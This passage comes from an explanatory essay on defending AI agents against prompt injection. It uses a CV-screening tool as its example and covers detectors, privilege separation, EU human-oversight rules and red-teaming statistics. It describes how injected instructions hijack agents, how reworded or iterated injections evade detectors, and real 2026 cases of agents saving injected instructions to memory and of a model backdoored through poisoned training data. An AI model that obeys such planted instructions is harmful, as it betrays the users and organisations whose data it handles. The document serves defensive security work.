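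A much smaller model did better after Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, so it couldn't succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. It wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the file format, and cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 or more for the leading models. The screening company could make similar pairs from its own CVs.

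The company also has to choose how sensitive the detector should be. On pages in Markdown, a simple text format, the small model caught about 94% of attacks while wrongly flagging 7.4% of clean pages. A less sensitive setting wrongly flagged only 0.9% of clean pages but caught only about 84% of attacks. With that setting, the agency would miss five more attacks a month but avoid about 650 false alerts. That may be acceptable for attempts to gain first place but not for attempts to steal files, so the company might use the more sensitive setting only when a CV is about to trigger an email.

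A model that can recognise an attack may still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and, separately, asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it identified that injection as an attack when asked. Detection should therefore be a separate step, with an alert that stops the action.

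### When the attacker knows the detector

A detector's advertised catch rate may not apply to the files it checks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three free detectors, two of them from Meta, after setting each to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the instructions hidden in emails and tables to change how a model responded, such as by making it answer in another language. They also wrongly flagged between 3% and 40% of clean emails and tables.

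The detectors reacted mainly to harmful wording. One gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack score of 0.52 out of 1 when they stood alone, but only 0.07 when they were inside a document. This is a problem for the agency because "rank this applicant first" contains no alarming words and would appear in the middle of a CV. Sending only the doubtful cases to a recruiter wouldn't help much either. The detectors gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero, so those attacks wouldn't be flagged as doubtful.

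None of those attackers had tried to fool the detector. When Biswas used a language model to reword the injections, one detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99% and another's from 65% to 87%. But the softer wording also made the injections less effective on the target model, where their success rate fell from 38.5% to between 15% and 20%. About one injection in six both escaped the detector and worked.

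More persistent attackers succeed more often. Chen and colleagues put their small detector in front of an AI agent, where it blocked 94.5% of the original attacks. They also let an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Attempts allowed | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original injection) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
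| Up to 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Up to 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The detector mostly made the attacker work longer. That still helps in hiring, where an applicant usually gets one try and learns nothing from a rejection letter. But an attacker who gets an account on the same screening tool can practise in private and send the agency only the finished version. The company can make this harder by limiting how many CVs a new account can test and watching for accounts that repeatedly submit the same CV with small changes.

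Other designs also lose much of their advantage against stronger attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that rewrites whatever a tool returns and leaves out anything that looks like an injection. No attack got past it on a widely used benchmark, but 30% succeeded in a stronger set that included some generated by a language model that knew how the defence worked. The stronger set succeeded 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor, an earlier filter reported to let through fewer than 1% of attacks on the same benchmark.

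Monitoring activations does not solve the problem by itself either. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four existing detectors that use internal signals and found that they caught between 0% and 28% of jailbreaks written to evade them. A new detector, which follows how a prompt's position among known examples changes from layer to layer, still caught 76% on one model and 85% on another. The attackers in this test had full access to the model and the detector, which outsiders rarely have when a laboratory keeps its model private.

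Suppose the agency's applicants adapt and the detector's catch rate drops from 90% to 30%. The detector now misses 35 attacks a month and still raises about 100 false alarms. The agency's staff would see confirmed attacks fall from 45 to 15 a month and might well conclude that applicants had given up. To check whether attacks have fallen or the detector is missing more of them, the company needs to add its own doctored CVs to the incoming applications and count how many the detector catches.

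The drop matters most for the two monthly attempts to steal files, which would cause a leak about once in 25 months without a detector. A 90% catch rate would reduce that to about once in 250 months, but a 30% catch rate would reduce it only to about once in 36 months. This assumes the detector is equally good at catching both kinds of instruction, which the company would have to check.

### What a duty to detect would cost

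False alarms affect some people much more than others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. One detector flagged 4% of ordinary prompts but 55% of these. People who work in security, medicine or chemistry are therefore likely to be blocked far more often than an average refusal rate suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because of false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

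In the agency's case, the harm from false alarms depends on what the tool does with a flagged CV. If it rejects the CV, about 100 honest applicants a month lose their chance of an interview, which is far worse than the harm from the five attacks the detector misses. If it ignores only the suspicious passage and scores the rest, most of them lose nothing. A rule that only required companies to detect attacks would reward whichever detector flags the most files. A better rule would require companies to report both how many attacks their detector catches and how many false alarms it raises, measured on the kind of file the system handles.

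Detectors can also make a system less useful. In one of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, with no attacker present, a standard detector cut the share of ordinary tasks that an AI agent completed from 83% to 41%. Chen and colleagues' detector reduced task completion less, from 98% to 91%.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the best way to improve a detector is to study what people actually send. Chen and colleagues used more than a million pages, including emails, that a commercial browsing agent had read for its users over about a year. They masked personal details, had a language model replace names and addresses with invented ones, and had people check about a tenth of the rewritten pages. Sharma and colleagues got their harmless examples from contractors instead of users' conversations, although such examples may be less like real traffic.

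Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that a detector's extra calls to outside services could also leak private information. If the screening company sends every CV to a detection firm, that firm receives 10,000 people's employment histories a month to find 50 attacks. The screening company could avoid this by running a small detector on its own computers.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A company can comply with both by limiting what it logs. It could record the time, the detector's score and a hash of the file for every CV, and keep the suspicious passage from a flagged CV until someone has dealt with the alert. Detecting slow attacks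 requires keeping longer account histories, so a company that does this should be able to explain why the risk justifies it.

A duty to detect attacks can't work the same way for open-weight models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. Anthropic could do this because it runs the model itself. A laboratory that publishes its weights never sees what people type into the copies and can't suspend users. It can release a detector alongside the model, but a user who wants forbidden content won't install it.

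The duty could instead fall on whoever runs the model. If the screening company used downloaded weights, it could reasonably be required to monitor its tool, and it could train an activation probe, which it can't do with a rented model. Monitoring would protect the agency's applicants but wouldn't stop a criminal who runs the model at home, so for open-weight models any protection against that kind of misuse has to come before release.

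## Limiting what a system may do without human approval

Even a good detector would miss five of the recruitment agency's 50 doctored CVs each month, and the language model might follow the instructions hidden in them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed planted instructions, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A developer should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model and limit the harm the model can do when that happens.

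The developer can remove a dangerous action from the system or require human approval, meaning that a person must confirm the action before the system takes it. Where the system can do its job without the action, removal is usually safer because it doesn't depend on a person's attention. A recruiter who is tired at the end of a long day, for example, may approve anything.

### Giving the system less to misuse

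Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agency's tool needs to read one CV at a time, but it can open a folder of 10,000 people's files and email them anywhere. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) uses Willison's term, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data elsewhere. An attacker needs all three to steal data. The agency can't stop reading strangers' CVs, so the screening company has to restrict the tool's access to the folder or its ability to send email.

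*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and that it have less where possible. An agent often needs less. A senior recruiter may be entitled to open every file a company holds, but a program that scores CVs for that recruiter doesn't need most of them.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. The tools inside it need limits too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a common file-search command that can also run code on the files it finds, and suggest giving the agent a tool that can only search. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, explains that sandboxes take work to maintain because developers must configure each new ability separately,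 and that anything needing the network breaks the isolation.

The developer can also write a list of permitted actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence called Progent, which restricts which tools an agent may call and which values it may fill in. The screening company could use such a rule to let the tool send email only to addresses at the agency. But Progent made agents much less useful when Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested defences in *AgentDyn* on 60 complicated tasks, such as online shopping, with an average of 33 tools available for each. It was difficult to set accurate rules for so many tools. A screening tool with three or four functions should have less trouble.

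In the strictest version, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the results, so text in them can't hijack it. A shop's chatbot might only be able to find a customer's last order or link to the password page. Such a chatbot can't handle any request its developer didn't foresee.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

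A hijacked model can still choose the wrong action from a list of permitted ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore propose stricter designs, which aim to prevent any untrusted text an agent reads from triggering actions with harmful consequences.

One way to limit a system's actions is to have it commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant writes down two steps, read the calendar and email the boss, before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

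A developer can also split the work between two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text directly, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. In one version, the quarantined model puts its answer in a sealed variable, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing the contents. Ordinary software opens the variable only when a tool needs the value.

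CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines these ideas. Suppose a recruiter asks the tool to find the phone number in a CV and email it to a colleague called Dana:

1. The privileged model sees only the recruiter's request and writes a short program: open the CV, extract the phone number, email it to Dana.
2. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
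3. For the extraction step, the quarantined model reads the CV and returns a value.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks where the value came from and whether the rules allow it to go to Dana.

If the CV contains an instruction to email the whole folder to a stranger, the email isn't sent, because the program has no line that sends it and the model that read the instruction can't send email. The attacker can at most supply a false phone number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that separating instructions from data would stop many injections, but that false data could still corrupt the details of an action.

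*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such designs. In the table, AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and SWE-bench is a set of real software bugs to fix.

| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
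| SWE-bench with attacks | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench with attacks | Two models, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench with attacks | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, because Hu and colleagues allowed it three attempts instead of the default ten, and they note that the original paper reported about 35%. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and a better planner might reduce the loss.

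However, AgentDojo is an easy test for designs that plan ahead. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. Every task in their own benchmark does, and CaMeL and two other designs that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness there. For instance, a shopping agent may reach the checkout and find a message telling it to log in first. The agent has to follow this instruction to buy anything, even though it comes from an outside page. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters because it writes a program for each request, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

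Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues' own design, gives up some strictness to avoid these losses. One agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. It sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second agent that can take them. The idea is that attacks on recent models usually need a lot of text, so a short hint can hold useful information but not a persuasive attack. A detector also checks each hint.

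When Hu and colleagues attacked Twin Agent with knowledge of how it worked, they could get the first agent to pass on a malicious hint every time. The second agent then carried out the attack in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. None of those 11 attacks succeeded again in five reruns each, so the successes were partly luck, but an attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable attack. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent on the software tasks, and it offers no formal guarantee.

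The agency can use a simpler design to rank CVs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include CV screening among their case studies, suggest giving each CV to a separate copy of the model that can return only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary software then sorts the results. An order hidden in a CV to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company has no effect, because the model reading it sees no other applicants. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies a similar rule to agents in general. The quarantined part of the agent can pass on restricted kinds of data but never free text.

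This design stops both of the monthly attempts to steal files. But the 48 applicants who want first place can still try, because a model that follows their instructions can return a score of 100 in the correct format. The agency also can no longer ask open questions, such as why one candidate is better than another, unless the company builds a safe template for the answer.

### What Article 14 asks for

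A person has to supervise actions that are too risky to leave to the model but too useful to remove. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Like the other high-risk rules, this requirement will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them in, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

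- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For the agency, a safe halt might mean the tool finishes the CV it is reading, sends nothing more, and keeps a list of the applicants it hasn't scored.

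Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The power to override may be enough for a CV score, which a recruiter can still correct. But the requirement that measures match the risk seems to call for prior approval of an email with 10,000 attachments, or for removing the function that sends it.

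Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to AI agents, because people buy agents so that they don't have to supervise them. A stop button is also useful only if someone is watching. And whether oversight works depends on how people behave. A provider could satisfy the wording about automation bias with a good training course and a clear screen, while the recruiters carried on approving whatever the tool suggested.

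### How often people notice

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, whose programming agent used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier account put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

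Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out what people miss. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

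Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace. The testers were also not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the gap is very large, and one would expect fatigue to cause a decline over 50 requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

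People are better at finding mistakes when they are alerted to a problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with an AI agent. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes in the agent's code that automatic checks didn't catch. For 79% of the mistakes they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a failed check pointed to the problem, they readily found it.

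The extra alertness after a visible failure may wear off quickly. Participants caught half of the silent mistakes that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the mistakes were planted bugs, not attacks. Something an attacker actively hides would presumably be harder to catch.

People also don't easily recognise that someone has tampered with a page. *SusBench* (2025) added manipulative pop-ups and offers to shopping websites. When asked afterwards, 25 of 29 participants thought these additions came from the websites themselves. They were sales tricks, not prompt injections, but a recruiter who checks a doctored web page faces a similar problem if the planted part looks like the rest of the page.

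### Designing the approval step

The first choice is which actions need approval. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check, since programmers can undo those edits. The mode checks riskier actions and is designed never to approve some of them, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Similarly, the agency's tool could score CVs and send standard acknowledgements without approval, but need approval to change the archive of past decisions.

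It may also help to request approval less often and for bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may reject plans because they want a different feature, not because they've spotted a danger, but they at least seem to be reading them. The agency could have a recruiter approve one list of 500 interviewees instead of 500 separate invitations.

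Next, the company and the agency must decide who approves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent mistakes and beginners 17%, though only seven advanced programmers and six beginners took part. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This suggests choosing someone who knows the work, such as a recruiter who can tell that a score of 96 is absurd for a particular applicant.

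Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 80% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they catch 96% (1 − 0.2²). If both rely on the same misleading screen, the second adds very little.

The approval screen matters because an attack can mislead the approver as well as the model. If the model writes the description of a proposed action, an attacker who controls the model can make it describe a theft of files as a routine update. Ordinary software should therefore supply the facts, including the actual recipient, the actual attachments, and the text of the CV beside an image of the page. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. A human approver may need some explanation, but it should be clearly separate from the facts.

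An attack that happens in stages can get past even an accurate approval screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hijacked coding agent, instead of asking to install a malicious package, could mention it in the code it writes, where the user might see it and install it later.

Reviewers also need time. People in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so making everyone wait 11 minutes wouldn't produce the same results. Still, a company can't expect a reviewer to open the CV if it wants a decision in ten seconds. Given the decline after 50 requests, spreading 145 alerts over the month would also be sensible.

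Finally, the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's automatic mode hands the decision to the user, or shuts down if no user can respond. The equivalent for an email is to leave it unsent. But an honest applicant whose flagged CV is still waiting when interviews begin has in effect been rejected, so the tool could instead score the visible text alone once a deadline passes.

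### The agent attacks reported in July 2026

Several findings about AI agents came out in July 2026, and a different safeguard was weak or missing in each.

The first concerned Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that can read a user's email, documents and calendar. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Manifold found that another browser extension could still start these tasks by forging a click, because the assistant never checked whether a person had clicked. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that limiting the tasks did not limit who could request them.

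Human approval was the safeguard that still worked, because by default the user had to click on an approval box before the assistant read anything. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" had no such protection. Manifold also found that a setting in the web address of the assistant's panel could turn off all permission checks. Outsiders had no direct way to change the setting, but the web address is a poor place for it. Manifold had reported both problems in May, and Anthropic hadn't released a fix by 14 July.

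In the second case, which The Next Web describes, researchers emailed malicious instructions to an inbox connected to an AI agent. More than half the time, the agent saved the instructions in its long-term memory without telling the user, so the instructions could influence later conversations. The agent lacked a check on what it could write to memory. Developers can easily overlook this check because saving a note looks much less dangerous than sending an email.

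In the third case, the attack happened before anyone used the agent. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep poisoned a downloadable model with ten training examples, for less than £75, so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. The weak point was the inspection of components. A design like CaMeL would not help if the poisoned model were the trusted planner, although tight permissions would still limit what the program it wrote could do. A human reviewer would have to find the hole in code that otherwise worked, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues mostly missed mistakes of this kind.

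One weakness is that connectors, which link chatbots to services such as Gmail and Slack, can change after a user approves them. The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors and found that 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, and four of the new ones could destroy data. A user who approved it at the start had approved a much less powerful connector. Approval should therefore cover a specific list of tools, and the system should require new approval when the list grows.

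In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make coding agents use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent would have had access only to the project it was working on, and so would have had less data to reveal.

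### What approval achieves for the agency

The agency's detector raises 145 alerts a month, of which 45 are real attacks. If reviewers spend four minutes on each alert, the work takes 580 minutes, or nearly ten hours. If they stop 80% of the 45 real attacks, they block 36 and wrongly approve nine. The detector also missed five, so 14 of the 50 doctored CVs reach the model. If the model follows the instructions in all of them, 14 attacks succeed.

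It is unclear whether 80% is realistic. If the reviewers did only as well as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did on silent mistakes, 32 attacks would get through, and if they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, 44 would. The agency's reviewers start with an alert that something may be wrong, which should help, but more than two-thirds of their alerts are false, so they may learn to expect a false alarm.

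Two of the 50 attacks each month are attempts to steal files. If these succeed at the same rate as the others (28%), the agency can expect 0.56 thefts a month, or about one every two months. With a model that obeys only 2% of hidden instructions, it can expect about one every two years.

Suppose the tool cannot send email outside the agency. The expected number of successful attacks falls only from 14 to about 13, because nearly all of them were attempts to gain first place. But the tool can no longer email everyone's files to a stranger, regardless of what the CV contains, how badly the model behaves or who clicks "approve". More careful review could not guarantee this.

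The tool also can't write to applicants any more. Ordinary mail software could send the fixed acknowledgements and invitations, but recruiters would have to write any personal replies. The company should also block other ways for data to leave, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a chatbot can leak data through a link or an image that loads from an attacker's website. A hijacked tool could still send misleading messages to the agency's own staff.

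Blocking outside email also reduces the reviewers' work, because the tool can then score the flagged CVs first and reviewers need to check only those that reach the top 500. If the 100 honest CVs among the alerts are typical, about five will reach the top 500. Even if all 45 real attacks do too, the reviewers will have 50 CVs to check instead of 145, and checking those 50 will take three hours and 20 minutes.

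### Who takes the blame for the click

Critics object that human approval often protects the developer more than anyone else. A company could build a tool that strangers can hijack, add an "approve" button, and respond to a leak by pointing out that a recruiter clicked it. (Whether a court would blame the recruiter is a separate question.) Anthropic acknowledges that approval requests place "the review burden on users". *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

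The objection is convincing when the developer has good reason to expect the reviewer to fail. A recruiter who gets an alert every few minutes, sees only the model's own summary and has to explain every delay to a manager isn't really making a decision. If the company knows that such reviewers catch one attack in seven, it can't honestly count them as a defence against the rest.

People should still approve some actions. A recruiter may know that the agency never sends files to a certain client, a fact that a detector can't work out from the text. Automated checks also make mistakes, and someone must be able to correct them. The developer should be able to show that its reviewers can and do refuse requests. Reviewers need few enough requests to read each one, evidence that doesn't come from the model, and permission to refuse without being punished for the delay. There should also be a firm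 limit on what a single mistaken approval can allow.

The company can test its reviewers as it tests its detector, by planting harmless doctored CVs among the alerts. If reviewers stop only 14% of the planted CVs, the company should redesign the review step or remove the action. It could also compare people working alone with people supervising the tool, without telling participants what manipulation to look for. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) made this comparison with a web-browsing agent.

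It should also record exactly what the screen showed for each approval. After a leak, investigators could see whether the recruiter ignored a warning about 10,000 attachments or approved something the tool had labelled "routine update".

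## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Planting doctored CVs tests the detector and the reviewers separately, but a regulator, or a court after a leak, will want to know whether the whole tool withstands someone trying to break it. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. How informative the result is depends on how hard the attackers were able to try.

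### What happens when attackers adapt

Most published defences have a low reported attack success rate, measured against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The reported success rate had been near zero for most of these defences, but it rose above 90% for most of them under the adapted attacks. The most resistant of four detectors still let 71% of attacks succeed. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online competition, and together they broke every defence they faced.

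Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes more information than an outsider would have, such as a detector's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken but didn't measure how much work that took. They also accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attackers, a group that probably includes most job applicants.

Later tests with much smaller budgets suggest the same thing. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a system that combines several safeguards that require few resources. The system marks off the user's text, restates the model's safety rules, and has the model reread its answer before releasing it. The researchers tried 300 forbidden requests on two small open models, first with fixed prompts and then with an automated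 attacker that had ten attempts at each request.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked AI agents that browse websites, using harmless-looking pop-ups that led to pages or files the attacker controlled. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also read the page's code. Most of these defences had barely worked against fixed pop-ups either, so adapting the attacks could raise the success rate only a little. Adapting made the clearest difference against SnapGuard, a detector that had stopped most of the fixed pop-ups.

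| Test | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Markers around trusted or untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Layered defence on Qwen | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Layered defence on Llama | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | SnapGuard, on an agent that also reads page code | 15.9% | 80.6% |

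The layered defence did better than any other defence Bayoumi and colleagues attacked this way, and it worked fairly well on Llama. A fixed test can also mislead a buyer choosing between two products. On Llama, fixed prompts got past the safety reminder alone 8.0% of the time and the markers alone 7.0% of the time, which is no real difference. With ten attempts per request, the attacker got past the reminder 16.3% of the time and the markers 31.3% of the time.

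### Steps of a test that others could rely on

The company should first write down what the attacker knows, what they can access and how long they can keep trying. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's parameters, those who see only its scores for possible answers, and those who see only the finished text. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since such secrets tend to get out. The company might test the recruitment agency's tool against an applicant who sends one CV and hears nothing back, and against a data thief who has read the manual and can make 200 attempts on a trial account.

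The thief may not be held back much by having no access to the agency's own copy. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues refined pages against one agent and then reused them against two others, where the pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

Next, before testing starts, the company defines what counts as a successful attack, so that the parties don't argue about it afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues avoid some of this disagreement by recording separately whether an agent reached the attacker's page, whether it did anything there, and whether it completed the harmful action. The company could record whether a doctored CV got past the detector, whether it changed the score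 by more than 10 points, and whether it changed who was interviewed. For theft, one applicant's file leaving the agency would count as success.

The definition should also cover who or what grades the results. Automated graders are models that an attack can fool, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

The test has to cover the whole system, including the PDF converter, the model, the detector, the email function and the recruiter's screen. In an early version of their defence, for example, Bayoumi and colleagues tried to spare ordinary users by adding a classifier that applied the safeguards only to requests it classed as risky. The classifier let 116 of the 300 harmful requests bypass the safeguards, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Testing the safeguards only on requests the classifier had flagged would have missed these attacks.

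The version tested also has to be the one customers use. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, broke the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

During the test, attackers must be free to see what failed and try something else. Much of their advantage may come just from trying again. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated part of their test on Qwen with an attacker that never saw the model's replies. It still broke the layered defence on 41 of 100 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 with fixed prompts. So vague rejection letters would not protect the agency from somebody who can apply many times.

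The company should repeat the test after each significant change, such as a new model, a new converter or a less sensitive detector. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Replaying old attacks can catch an earlier fix that has stopped working, but it is a weak test of a new model. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them once against Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked.

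If an engineer retries a reported attack once after a repair and it fails, that doesn't prove the repair worked, because the attack may have failed by chance. When Bayoumi and colleagues reran their adaptive attack with a different random seed, the totals stayed the same but about a quarter of the individual requests changed outcome.

Finally, the company reports its failures, including the number of attempts, the worst result, what it repaired and what it didn't test. It can give the exact text of the attacks to the regulator and publish only a general description. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected to find similar ones again. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported ones by launch. If it had published only the results after the repairs, readers would have had a very different impression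 of the safeguards.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers send the tool 300 doctored CVs, six months' worth for the agency, and none of them works. If each attack had a probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

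The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. (When no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) But the agency receives 24 attempts a year to steal files, and if each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴). To get the upper limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

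The calculation also holds only for attacks like the ones the testers tried. If all 300 CVs contain white text, the result does not show whether an instruction inside a photograph would work. The 300 CVs may also amount to far fewer than 300 separate attempts. If the testers thought of 30 tricks and made ten versions of each, and all ten versions of a trick succeed or fail together, they have made only 30 separate attempts, and the upper limit is 9.5%. A report should therefore state how many different kinds of attack the testers used as well as how many files they sent.

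The second calculation concerns persistence. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An applicant with one try has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. A data thief with a trial account can keep trying and will probably get in by the end of the week, so the company can't use the 1% figure to describe its protection against both.

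Real attempts are rarely independent, though. On Qwen, fixed prompts beat the layered defence 9.7% of the time. If ten attempts at each request had been independent at that rate, the attacker would have succeeded on about 64% of requests, but the actual figure was 45%. On Llama, the same calculation gives 34%, but the actual figure was 11.7%. Some requests were presumably much harder than others, so repeated attempts at them mostly failed. Measuring success at a stated number of attempts is safer than calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt.

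### How long the strongest safeguards now last

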